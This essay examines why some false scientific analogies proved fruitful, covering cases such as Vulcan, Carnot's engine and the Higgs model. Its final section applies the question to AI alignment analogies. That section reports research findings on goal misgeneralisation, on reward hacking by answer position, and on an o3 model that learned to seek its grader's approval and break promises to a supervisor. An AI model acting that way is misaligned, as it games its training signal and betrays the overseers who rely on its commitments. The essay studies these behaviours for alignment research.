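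Le Verrier later found a similar problem with the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. In 1859 he reported that the pull of the other planets accounted for 527 arcseconds of it per century but left another 38 unexplained. He reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed an unseen mass inside Mercury's orbit.

Chapman (2001), in *Le Verrier*, describes the astronomer as "flushed by his success" with Neptune, but at first Le Verrier was more careful than this suggests. He calculated that a single planet at about a sixth of the earth's distance from the sun would need roughly the mass of Mercury. Such a planet would be bright enough that someone should have noticed it during an eclipse, and someone should also have seen it cross the sun. He therefore thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

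A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a small dark spot cross the sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him without warning, questioned him and came away convinced. He calculated an orbit for the supposed planet and named it Vulcan. Another astronomer said he had been watching the sun from Brazil at the same moment and had seen nothing unusual.

Observers failed to find Vulcan during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869. In 1878 the American astronomer James Watson saw two reddish objects near the eclipsed sun and took at least one of them for a new planet. Lewis Swift also reported a planet, but his positions did not match Watson's. Watson's telescope had no scales for reading off positions, so he had marked them in pencil on cardboard circles. His rival Christian Peters argued that Watson had seen two ordinary stars. Watson spent the last year of his life building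 an underground observatory to look for Vulcan in daylight, but nobody ever saw a star through it. In 1908 astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed 300 stars around an eclipsed sun and found that all of them were already known.

Some astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the law of gravity. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution, which is 0.104 arcseconds for Hall's value. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so its orbit would turn by the 43 arcseconds that astronomers by then thought they had to explain. But the moon makes 1,337 revolutions a century, so its orbit would turn by an extra 139 arcseconds, which did not fit its observed motion. Einstein's general theory of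 relativity gave the right figure for Mercury in 1915 without a new planet.

In *From the Editor*, which introduces William Sheehan and Tony Misch's history of the search for Vulcan, Ridpath (2016) calls Le Verrier's failure the first step in the overthrow of Newton's dynamics. The credit for that belongs to his calculation of Mercury's unexplained motion, not to the analogy with Neptune, which led only to fifty years of fruitless searching. Yet the analogy was unusually close. Le Verrier applied the same law of gravity to the same kind of evidence in both cases, and he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. Even Vulcan may be well known mainly because Einstein solved the problem it was meant to solve.

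### Electric earthquakes and other forgotten analogies

Franklin's comparison of lightning with laboratory electricity is famous because it was right. At about the same time, the English physician William Stukely, in *On the Causes of Earthquakes* (1750), compared earthquakes with electricity and concluded that an earthquake was "an electrical Shock". Supporters argued that only electricity could explain how a tremor reached distant places seemingly at the same instant. The fastest earthquake waves actually take about 17 seconds to travel 100 kilometres, a delay that people could not have measured without synchronized clocks. The theory was fashionable for decades, and most Italian scholars used it to explain the disastrous Calabrian earthquake of 1783. It disappeared early in the nineteenth century and contributed nothing lasting to the study of earthquakes.

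An analogy between magnets and batteries led to similar mistakes. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 had two opposite poles, like a magnet, and could split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Some experimenters soon reported that magnets had chemical effects too. In 1820 even Fresnel announced that he had decomposed water with a magnet, then withdrew the claim. The expectation had some merit, since Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current.

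One way to find forgotten analogies is to search a whole journal. Gingras and Guay (2011), in *The Uses of Analogies in Seventeenth and Eighteenth Century Science*, looked for every word beginning with "analog" in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* from 1665 to 1780. They found such words in 358 documents, about 6 per cent of the total, many by little-known authors. Their aim was to classify how people used analogies, not to find out how often the analogies were right, but modern science can settle some of their examples:

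| Source | What the analogy suggested | What scientists now think |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, 1666 | The moons of Jupiter and Saturn turn as ours does | Right, as all five moons then known keep one face towards their planet |
| Frank Nicholls, 1730 | Two layers of fibres in a leaf work like arteries and veins | Partly right, as separate vessels carry water in and sugar out, but no heart pumps them |
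| T. Madden, 1731 | Laurel water kills by the same process as an epileptic fit | Wrong, as it contains cyanide, which stops cells from using oxygen |
| John Michell, 1767 | Stars whiter than the sun are also brighter, as whiter fires are | Right about the light from each unit of surface |

These four examples cannot give a success rate either, because Gingras and Guay chose them to illustrate types of use. Some authors in the journal distrusted reasoning by analogy. In 1748 the naturalist John Needham warned that it "is but too apt to lead us into Mistakes", in a paper that wrongly argued that microscopic animals could arise from decaying matter.

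### Was Carnot lucky?

Survivorship bias also makes it hard to learn from a single success. Norton traced Sadi Carnot's reversible engine to his father Lazare's theory of machines. People who accept this history still disagree about whether Sadi had a method worth copying or was just one lucky guesser among many.

The argument for luck is that the analogy was weak, since physicists later gave up Lazare's theory of collisions, and a bad analogy is more likely to lead to a good theory by luck than by skill. Perhaps a thousand people had ideas that looked about as promising, each with one chance in a thousand of being right. On average one would succeed. We could then learn as much from any of the others as from Carnot, and perhaps more, since the failures would show what people cannot work out in advance.

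The argument for method is that blind guessing would never have worked. If only one in 10⁶⁰ possible ideas were right, even a million guesses would almost certainly all miss. Something must have narrowed the search, and the best candidate is Lazare Carnot's work on how machines waste motion, which applies to wasteful systems in general. Many people were working on steam engines, but nobody seems to have rediscovered Sadi Carnot's limit in the 25 years after he published it.

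Defenders of luck reply that they mean a choice among ideas that informed people already find plausible, not a blind guess, and that even very able people often choose wrongly. The 25 years of silence are also weak evidence. If engineers produced ten plausible ideas a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the chance that none would be right in 25 years is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78 per cent.

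Those who reject the luck explanation can fairly ask why good background knowledge should raise the odds from one in 10⁶⁰ to one in a thousand but no further. Its defenders can answer that one in a thousand is an estimate based on the number of ideas people tried, not a limit on what knowledge can do.

Norton's evidence shows where Carnot's idea probably came from, but we can't learn from it how many others borrowed from the theory of machines and got nowhere. We would need to know that to call the borrowing a good method.

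### Watching scientists at work

Some psychologists have avoided the problem by recording scientists before anyone knew what they would discover. For *How scientists think*, Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He chose projects that had just started or were about to start, and some of them later failed. He interviewed the researchers before and after their weekly meetings and recorded the meetings, because he found that people often could not remember how an idea had developed.

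He analysed 16 meetings and found 99 analogies, between 2 and 14 in each. He counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change an idea.

| What the scientists compared | Number |
|---|---|
| Two things in the same organism | 40 |
| Two different organisms | 57 |
| Biology and something outside it | 2 |

In one of the two distant analogies, a scientist compared a chance result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Scientists used both analogies to explain something to colleagues, and neither produced a hypothesis. Hypotheses mostly came from comparisons with other organisms. For example, a scientist studying a gene in the malaria parasite could search a database for a similar gene in clams and guess that the two did the same job. In interviews after the meetings, the scientists rarely remembered the analogies they had used.

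*Analogies Out of the Blue* (Saner and Schunn, 1999) compared five laboratory meetings in a psychology department with three formal talks there. About 80 per cent of the analogies in both settings came from within psychology. Speakers at the formal talks reasoned from about five of their seven more distant analogies (71 per cent), while people at the laboratory meetings mentioned seven and reasoned from none. These numbers are small, but they suggest that scientists may add striking comparisons when they present finished work, which would make the historical record misleading.

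The results may not apply to physics. For *Making expert processes visible*, Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 theoretical physicists about a recently completed project and identified 87 uses of analogy. In seven interviews, the physicists described comparing systems that looked very different but shared the same mathematics. One of them opened a textbook on lasers for an unrelated project, saw an equation he had been struggling with, and realised he could use the existing theory of ordinary lasers to design one based on mechanical vibrations.

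Part of the difference comes from how a field is defined. Saner and Schunn counted all of psychology as one field, and by that standard a comparison between magnets and galaxies stays within physics. Carnot's and Maxwell's analogies were also between branches of physics, so they resemble the theorists' analogies more than the biologist's monkey analogy.

The interviews also have a survivorship problem, because every project was finished. They relied on the physicists' memories as well. Verostek and colleagues found only one analogy based on surface resemblance alone. A physicist tried to apply a standard method to a circuit element that looked like others he had worked with, but the mathematics was too hard. He was stuck for two years, until a different analogy let him solve the problem in a few days.

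### Would the result have come anyway?

Even a complete list of analogies would not show which ones made a difference. If half of the 20 fruitful analogies in the invented example accompanied results that scientists would have reached anyway, the share that made a difference would be 1 per cent rather than 2.

Working independently, Lorenz reached an electrical theory of light without Maxwell's model, and Menger reached marginal utility without the physics of energy. The analogies were therefore not necessary for these results, but they may still have brought them sooner or in a more useful form.

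People can also credit the wrong analogy for a discovery. Dunbar cites historians who argue that the solar system played no part in Rutherford's discovery of the nucleus, and that the chemist August Kekulé's vision of a snake biting its tail played no part in his discovery that benzene is a ring. Their argument does not apply to Bohr, who used orbits in his calculation. But if scientists remember the vivid analogies from their lectures and forget the modest ones they used in their research, their memoirs are poor evidence of what helped them.

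### Criteria chosen afterwards

A feature that all the successes share may also not be the reason they succeeded. Suppose that all 20 fruitful analogies in the example came with ready-made mathematics, but so did 490 of the 980 sterile ones. Then only 20 of the 510 analogies with ready-made mathematics, about 4 per cent, were fruitful. An analogy with ready-made mathematics would have twice the overall chance of success, but would still usually fail, as Vulcan did.

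With few cases and many possible features, some feature will often fit by accident. If eight analogies are compared on 100 features, each present or absent at random, any one feature has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly separating the fruitful analogies from the sterile ones, and there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will do so. A rule for recognising fruitful analogies therefore needs testing on cases other than those that suggested it.

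### A better sample

Researchers could settle these questions with a sample that starts from analogies rather than discoveries. They would record every analogy in a set of new projects, as Dunbar did, and note what each one implied about its target. They would decide in advance what counts as false and as fruitful, and follow the failures as carefully as the successes. They would also need similar projects that did not use the analogy, to estimate what would have happened without it.

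The sample would have to be large. If 2 per cent of false analogies are fruitful, a sample of 99 would contain about two on average, with a 14 per cent chance of containing none. Comparing one kind of analogy with another would take thousands. The researchers might also have to wait a long time for results, since mathematicians took more than a century to prove Tait's conjectures about knots. They could avoid the wait by using old journals, for example by checking every prediction in the 358 documents that Gingras and Guay found. That would include many forgotten authors, but it would miss analogies that people gave up before publishing anything.

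## What separated the fruitful false analogies from the sterile ones?

A rule for recognising fruitful analogies is useful only if people can apply it before they know how an analogy will turn out. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes an analogy good. Most were asking when an analogy is sound or worth working on, not when a false one is fruitful, but their accounts can be tested against the cases here.

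### Connected relations

The American psychologist Dedre Gentner thinks that people who use an analogy well carry over relations and ignore surface likeness. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they match the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. They carry over the idea that the central body attracts the others and is much heavier, which makes them revolve around it. They ignore the sun's colour and heat, which have nothing to do with the orbits. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

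Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, contrast Carnot's analogy between a waterfall and a heat engine with the alchemists' analogies. Carnot paired each part of the waterfall with one part of the engine, so he could ask whether another relation, proportionality, also held for the engine.

The alchemists matched each of seven metals with a planet and a colour. Gold went with the sun and yellow because they look alike. Tin went with Jupiter and blue, partly because Jupiter was the god of the sky. Lead went with Saturn because both seemed slow and heavy, and with black because Saturn was the lord of death, which people connected with night. Each match depended on a different kind of link, so nobody could use one to work out another. As late as 1727 the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave reasoned from chemical symbols. A circle stood for gold,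 and the sign for copper was a circle with a cross, where the cross meant something corrosive. He concluded that copper was really gold mixed with corrosive matter.

Hentschel's *Die Funktion von Analogien in den Naturwissenschaften* also links an analogy's fruitfulness to the depth and breadth of its connections. His example of a largely sterile analogy is the comparison of people to clocks, since it made no sense to look for cogs in the brain.

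The contrast with alchemy is weaker evidence for systematicity than it seems. The alchemists hid their recipes, had spiritual as well as practical aims, and knew far less about metals than Carnot knew about engines. Gentner and Jeziorski accept that ignorance explains part of the difference. Alchemy also produced useful compounds and alloys, though these probably came more from furnace work than from analogies with the planets.

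Systematicity also does not distinguish Bohr's atom from Nagaoka's. Nagaoka's Saturn-like atom had the same relations as Gentner's example but predicted no spectral lines. Bohr added Planck's constant, which has no counterpart in the solar system.

More systematic analogies can even be less convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some scientists take as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is better for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder. Gentner and Jeziorski, however, offer their principles as a test of whether an analogy is sound, and treat checking its conclusions as a separate task.

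### No known obstacle

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, sets two conditions. The features the source shares with the target must be clearly connected, in the source, to the feature one wants to infer. There must also be no known difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

*Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics* (Fraser, 2022) illustrates this with the English chemist Joseph Priestley. Priestley knew that there is no electric force inside a uniformly charged hollow shell. There is also no gravitational force inside a uniform hollow shell, which follows from the inverse-square law of gravity. Priestley correctly inferred that electric force obeys an inverse-square law too. For gravity, a mathematical proof connects the law to the absence of force inside the shell, and nothing then known about electricity ruled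 out the same connection there.

Bartha's conditions would have counted against Nagaoka's analogy, because physicists already knew in 1904 that electrons, unlike the particles in Saturn's rings, repel each other. The conditions would seem to count against Bohr's analogy as well, because physicists knew in 1913 that an orbiting electron, unlike a planet, should radiate its energy away. A defender of Bartha can fairly reply that Bohr never argued from the stability of planets to the stability of atoms, so the difference did not damage his argument. But then one can apply the test only after deciding exactly what the analogy was for.

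Le Verrier's search for Vulcan is a harder case. His argument met both conditions quite well, since the same law of gravity applied and a ring of small bodies might have escaped notice, but there was nothing to find.

### A shared fact

Norton doubts that any general scheme separates good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal scheme. For Norton, each good analogy depends on a particular fact that holds for both the source and the target. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops. His reasoning worked because light casts shadows the same way on the moon as on the earth.

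For the two Carnots, the shared fact is that ordinary machines and heat engines both run on processes that waste the power to do work, so a method for reducing the waste in one is likely to help with the other. Norton shows that the parallel still holds if the modern theory of heat replaces caloric.

The waterfall has a more specific similarity to the engine, since Carnot's proof about reversible engines also works for water wheels if one replaces caloric with water and temperature with height.

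Norton's account is probably the best explanation of how a false analogy can succeed. People who use the analogy are wrong about one feature, but their result depends on another that the source and target do share. The account is less useful for judging an analogy in advance. Galileo knew how shadows form, but nobody in 1824 could have said as clearly as Norton does what machines and heat engines have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, if Norton is right, there are no useful criteria for most arguments from analogy.

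### Borrowed methods

In *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, Nyrup asks why it was reasonable to work on the liquid drop model of the nucleus before there was much reason to believe it. Nyrup answers that physicists could reuse the mathematics of drops, which saved work and made any resulting explanation easier to understand. The paper also considers the idea that analogies are worth pursuing because they promise to unify different parts of science. This fits the mechanical ether, which would have brought light under the laws of mechanics, but not the liquid drop model, because nobody expected the physics of water drops and of nuclei to become one theory.

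On this view, the physicists were mainly investigating whether treating a nucleus as a drop could explain its mass and, later, fission, rather than whether a nucleus is like a drop. This helps to explain why the model outlived the discovery that nucleons move almost independently, since it could still give useful values for nuclear energies.

The British physicist Norman Campbell disagreed that analogies save work. He wrote in 1920 that inventing a theory to explain a set of laws is easy, but inventing one that also preserves an analogy is hard. Nyrup replies that scientists sometimes have too many possible theories, and then a restriction that favours good ones is welcome.

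Le Verrier had the same reason to pursue Vulcan, since he could reuse methods that had just worked. Nyrup's account can show that a scientist chose sensibly, but a sensible choice may still produce no useful results.

### The Higgs model

The Higgs model, which explains how some elementary particles get their mass, came from an analogy with superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold. In the early 1960s, particle physicists thought that the kind of theory they wanted to use required force-carrying particles to be massless, which did not fit the weak nuclear force. A theorem also seemed to require other massless particles, which nobody had found. In a superconductor, however, light behaves as though its particles had mass, and the unwanted massless particles do not appear.

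*The Anderson-Higgs Mechanism* quotes the American physicist Philip Anderson, who concluded from superconductors that "the way is now open" for a similar theory of particles. But because the theory of superconductors does not obey special relativity, many physicists were not convinced until Peter Higgs and others produced relativistic models in 1964.

Fraser, in *The non-miraculous success of formal analogies in quantum theories*, compares the formula for a superconductor's energy, F, with the one for the energy of the Higgs field, V:

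F = Fₙ + a|ψ|² + (b/2)|ψ|⁴

V = μ²|φ|² + λ|φ|⁴

Here Fₙ is the energy of the ordinary metal, ψ describes all the superconducting electrons together, and φ is the Higgs field. The other letters are numbers that set the shape of each curve, and b and λ are positive. If a is positive, the energy is lowest when ψ is zero, and the metal is ordinary. If a is negative, the energy is lowest when |ψ|² = −a/b, and the metal becomes a superconductor. If μ² is negative, the energy is lowest when |φ|² = −μ²/2λ. The Higgs field is then nonzero even in empty space, and the particles that carry the weak force get their mass by interacting with it.

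The physics behind the two formulas is very different. Electrons make up ψ, but not φ. Cooling the metal turns the coefficient *a* negative, but temperature has no counterpart in the Higgs model. Fraser and Koberinski (2016), in *The Higgs mechanism and superconductivity*, conclude that the change in a superconductor is a process with a cause, while its counterpart in the Higgs model is neither causal nor a process in time. Fraser explains the match between the formulas largely by the method of approximation. Both formulas keep only even powers and stop at the fourth, which is the simplest way to get the effect.

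The discovery in 2012 of the Higgs boson, the particle that the model predicts, is evidence against Bartha's view that a good analogy in science needs at least one similarity of known physical significance. Fraser replies that an analogy between equations alone can show how to build a model of the target, though not what the target is like. Fraser's main example is from 1974, when Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut used a method for studying magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism to solve problems in particle physics. They needed to know only that the method worked, which they could check by calculation.

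Physicists did not claim that empty space is full of superconducting electrons, so the superconductor analogy was not false. But it shows that an analogy can be fruitful even when the things compared do not have similar parts or causes. Fraser's *Formal analogies in the development of electromagnetism and the Higgs model* makes the same point about Maxwell, whose pictures helped him use the mathematics although they did not describe what physically existed.

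### Six tests

These accounts and cases suggest six questions that people could have asked at the time:

1. **Relations:** Did the users say what corresponded to what, and how the parts depended on each other?
2. **Number:** Did the analogy yield a figure that people could compare with a measurement?
3. **Correction:** Could users check it fairly quickly and cheaply, and replace a part that failed without losing the rest?
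4. **Fiction:** Did they say which parts they did not believe?
5. **Mathematics:** Could they solve the equations for the question they cared about?
6. **Method:** Could someone who rejected the picture still use the method?

The question about fiction is old. In 1608 the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote that he too played with symbols, but "I do not forget that I am playing".

The table lists scores for seven analogies that were fruitful in their intended field, then seven that were sterile there. "Part" means the analogy partly passed.

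| Analogy | Relations | Number | Correction | Fiction | Mathematics | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fruitful** | | | | | | |
| Heat engine as waterfall | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Light as waves in an elastic ether | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maxwell's cells and wheels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Atom as solar system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
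| Nucleus as liquid drop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Organism as feedback machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utility as energy | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes |
| **Sterile** | | | | | | |
| Atom as vortex ring | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Part |
| Neuron as switch | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atom as Saturn | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Vulcan as another Neptune | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
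| Lines on Mars as canals | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Earthquake as electric shock | Part | No | No | No | No | No |
| Metals as planets | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Carnot's analogy gets "Part" for correction because Clausius needed to change only one assumption, but nobody did so for 26 years. Maxwell gets "Part" for fiction because he did not claim the wheels were real but did believe in the ether.

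### Which tests discriminate?

Counting only the clear passes gives this result:

| Test | Fruitful analogies that passed, out of 7 | Sterile analogies that passed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 7 | 4 |
| Number | 6 | 1 |
| Correction | 5 | 0 |
| Fiction | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 3 |
| Method | 7 | 2 |

The fruitful analogies differed most clearly from the sterile ones in giving numerical predictions and in being corrected. A plausible reason is that a false analogy contains at least one mistake, and its users benefit most if they can find the mistake and keep the rest. Bohr corrected his treatment of the nucleus within months of Fowler's objection, whereas Le Verrier's successors had to wait for eclipses to look for Vulcan.

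Explicit relations and solvable mathematics look necessary for a fruitful analogy, but not sufficient. These requirements rule out the alchemists' planets and the canals on Mars, but not Nagaoka's atom or Vulcan, which were also sterile. Scientists today can usually state their relations clearly, so requiring explicit relations probably rules out few modern analogies.

The method test partly repeats the definition of a fruitful analogy, so it is informative only if someone applies it early, as Maxwell did when he derived light waves again without the cells.

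Whether scientists said which parts of an analogy were fiction hardly separates the fruitful analogies from the sterile ones. Carnot relied on caloric and Fresnel on an elastic ether, and both got lasting results. McCulloch and Pitts carefully said what they did not believe about neurons, but physiologists gained little from their model. Labeling the fiction probably keeps people from believing too much, which matters when an analogy serves as evidence, but it does not make the analogy more productive.

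These counts are weak evidence, because the tests came from the same cases they were used to score, and the outcomes were already known. The Higgs model was not one of those cases. It does badly on correction, since physicists needed 48 years and a huge particle collider to find the boson. This fits the explanation above, because the analogy made no false claim for them to correct, but it also shows that a slow test is not a sign of failure.

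### The cases that do not fit

Kelvin's vortex atom had explicit equations and clear relations, but it still failed as physics. One reason is that the equations were hard to solve. Molinari's more specific explanation is that analogies fail in this way when their users cannot relax a simplification without losing what they wanted to explain. Kelvin wanted vortices to explain why atoms last, and a vortex ring is stable if its core is treated as vanishingly thin. But in 1973 Sheila Widnall and John Sullivan showed that a ring with a core of realistic thickness is almost always unstable. Carnot's limit, by contrast, survived when physicists stopped assuming that heat is conserved.

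This would be a good seventh test, but Kelvin could not have completed it because the calculation came more than eighty years after he gave up. He did suspect the answer, and others kept working on the theory partly because they had no good alternative.

The Vulcan analogy passes four of the six tests. It failed mainly because Newton's law is slightly wrong so close to the sun, which no comparison between Mercury and Uranus could have revealed.

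The analogy of the neuron as a switch also passes four tests, but not the one that requires a number. Its lasting results were in computing, just as the vortex atom's were mostly in mathematics. An analogy may therefore be worth keeping even after it fails in its own field, if its method can be used without it.

The analogy between utility and energy is the exception among the fruitful cases. It gave economists no number to check, and they took about forty years after Fisher's table to correct it. But they could use its mathematics without believing that satisfaction was anything like energy.

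## How can an AI alignment analogy be judged before we know whether it is true?

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who worry about it often have to reason about systems that nobody has built yet, so they compare them with familiar things. Some compare training an AI to evolution, or to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but dangerous when grown. Others compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Scientists eventually rejected caloric and the ether, but we don't yet know whether these newer analogies are accurate.

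### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, yet it produced humans who use contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay on this puzzle, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined creatures who cared only about spreading their genes. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and would see no point in sex with birth control. Evolution did not make us like that. The argument extends this to AI in five steps:

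1. Evolution selected our ancestors for one thing, reproduction.
2. It gave them many separate desires, such as a taste for sweet food, that led to reproduction in the world they lived in.
3. The world changed, and people went on following the desires when these no longer led to more children.
4. Training likewise selects an AI for one thing, a good score on its training tasks.
5. The AI may therefore acquire goals that earn good scores in training but lead somewhere else when its circumstances change.

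*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how a network could come to have a goal of its own. A network that must handle many situations may do better by searching for good answers than by memorising one for each. The goal that guides its search has to match the training objective only on the training data. In 2019 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues named such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the task of making its goal match the training objective became known as inner alignment.

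This is an argument that AI could go wrong. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the much stronger conclusion that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however its developers train it. As Lawfare summarises it, they compare such an AI to people, who crave ice cream and Doritos although evolution favours survival and reproduction. They also argue that training a mind to succeed trains it to want things, just as a good chess program will protect its queen.

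### How training differs from evolution

The formal analogy is good. Biologists describe how selection changes the average traits of a population, z, with an equation that the American biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz = G ∇ ln W

Here W is the population's average fitness, ∇ gives the direction in which its logarithm rises fastest, and G records how much the traits vary by inheritance. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, changes the network's weights, θ, by

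Δθ = −η ∇L

where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". Both processes take small steps in whatever direction improves a score.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, and a brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. That is more than 16,000 connections per bit, so genes cannot set them one by one. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to tuning a method that then trains a network, and think it unsurprising that the results are hard to predict. They consider a person's own learning a closer match to gradient descent. For example,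 a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a related objection to the usual story that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then released them into the modern world, where they behaved differently. He argued that people learn throughout their lives, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs. Their differences therefore do not show what one trained system does when its surroundings change.

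Developers also choose the training data and the rewards. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope noted that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can punish behaviour they dislike. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore proposes dogs as a better comparison, since breeders chose which animals reproduced and got companions that rarely attack people. But the essay also imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humans with owners who play with them more, so the comparison is not wholly reassuring.

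Pope's main target was a different use of evolution, the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly leap ahead of attempts to align them, as human abilities did. To explain the human leap, Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, assuming two a second, while evolution makes one. Death used to wipe out nearly all of that learning. Once culture passed on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers already put most of their computing into one long training run, so they have no similar store of lost learning to tap. Pope thinks AI could still advance very fast by doing AI research, but that evolution is not evidence either way.

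### What the defenders say

Quintin Pope would discard a precedent once we understand its mechanism and see that the mechanism is absent from AI. He gave the example of an imaginary carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that this standard is too strict because it would rule out most arguments from precedent. Pope replied that evolution and AI development, like the imaginary carmaker and other carmakers, are alike only on the surface.

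In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an AI pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist defends the analogy with evolution on the grounds that evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence, so we should learn what we can from it. That is a good reason to consider evolution, but we can't tell from a single example how often such processes go wrong.

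Other defenders accept the critics' point that developers choose the rewards, and replace evolution with a designer. If someone had carefully planned the human brain, adding a reward for sweetness and an aversion to pain, video games, astrology and drugs that suppress appetite would still have surprised them. This version avoids the critics' objection, but it is no longer an argument from natural selection. It rests instead on the difficulty of predicting what a learner will learn from its rewards.

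The analogy between evolution and AI training can support opposite conclusions. *Against Coercion* (2026) starts from the fact that humans evolved a moral sense because it helped them cooperate, and suggests that sufficiently intelligent social AIs might converge on similar norms. Knowing only that evolution produced humans, someone could expect AIs either to depart from what they were selected for, as humans do when they use contraception, or to develop something like a conscience.

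### What experiments have found

The argument led to experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the best-known one, from 2022, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's old location. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong thing. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives two more examples. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys still collected every key when there were twice as many keys as chests and they needed only half. A language model that had learned to ask for missing numbers still asked a question when none were missing.

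Here the researchers did train one system and then change its surroundings, which answers Pope's objection for these small cases. They may not have needed the evolution analogy to think of these experiments, though. In 2018 researchers had already found that a program for detecting pneumonia relied on signs of which hospital took the X-ray. The analogy probably encouraged people to look for the same kind of error in systems' goals.

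Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such errors are predictable. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Shape mattered more than colour, and goals from early training persisted.

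Their explanation is that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and that training raises the target's value to a fixed level, mostly through the features the network notices most. Suppose the level is 5 and shape takes four times as large a share as colour. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross:

| | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
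| After the red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After the black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The black cross is already worth 4 when training on it starts, so the agent has little left to learn. It ends up valuing red more than black, although its latest target was black. Brown and Young fitted the full model, which has 57 adjustable numbers, only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The agents were simple and the mazes small, but the result is evidence against the claim that learned goals are practically impossible to predict.

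Language models make similar mistakes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position rather than their correctness.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a harder case, a model that tries to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. So they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other said that it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to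 a supervisor. They ran this experiment on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model more responsive to its estimate of what the grader wanted. This is a real alignment failure that arose in ordinary training, but it doesn't look much like contraception. People who use contraception ignore the reproduction that evolution selected them for, whereas the model late in training acted as though it had worked out what its training rewarded and tried to supply it.

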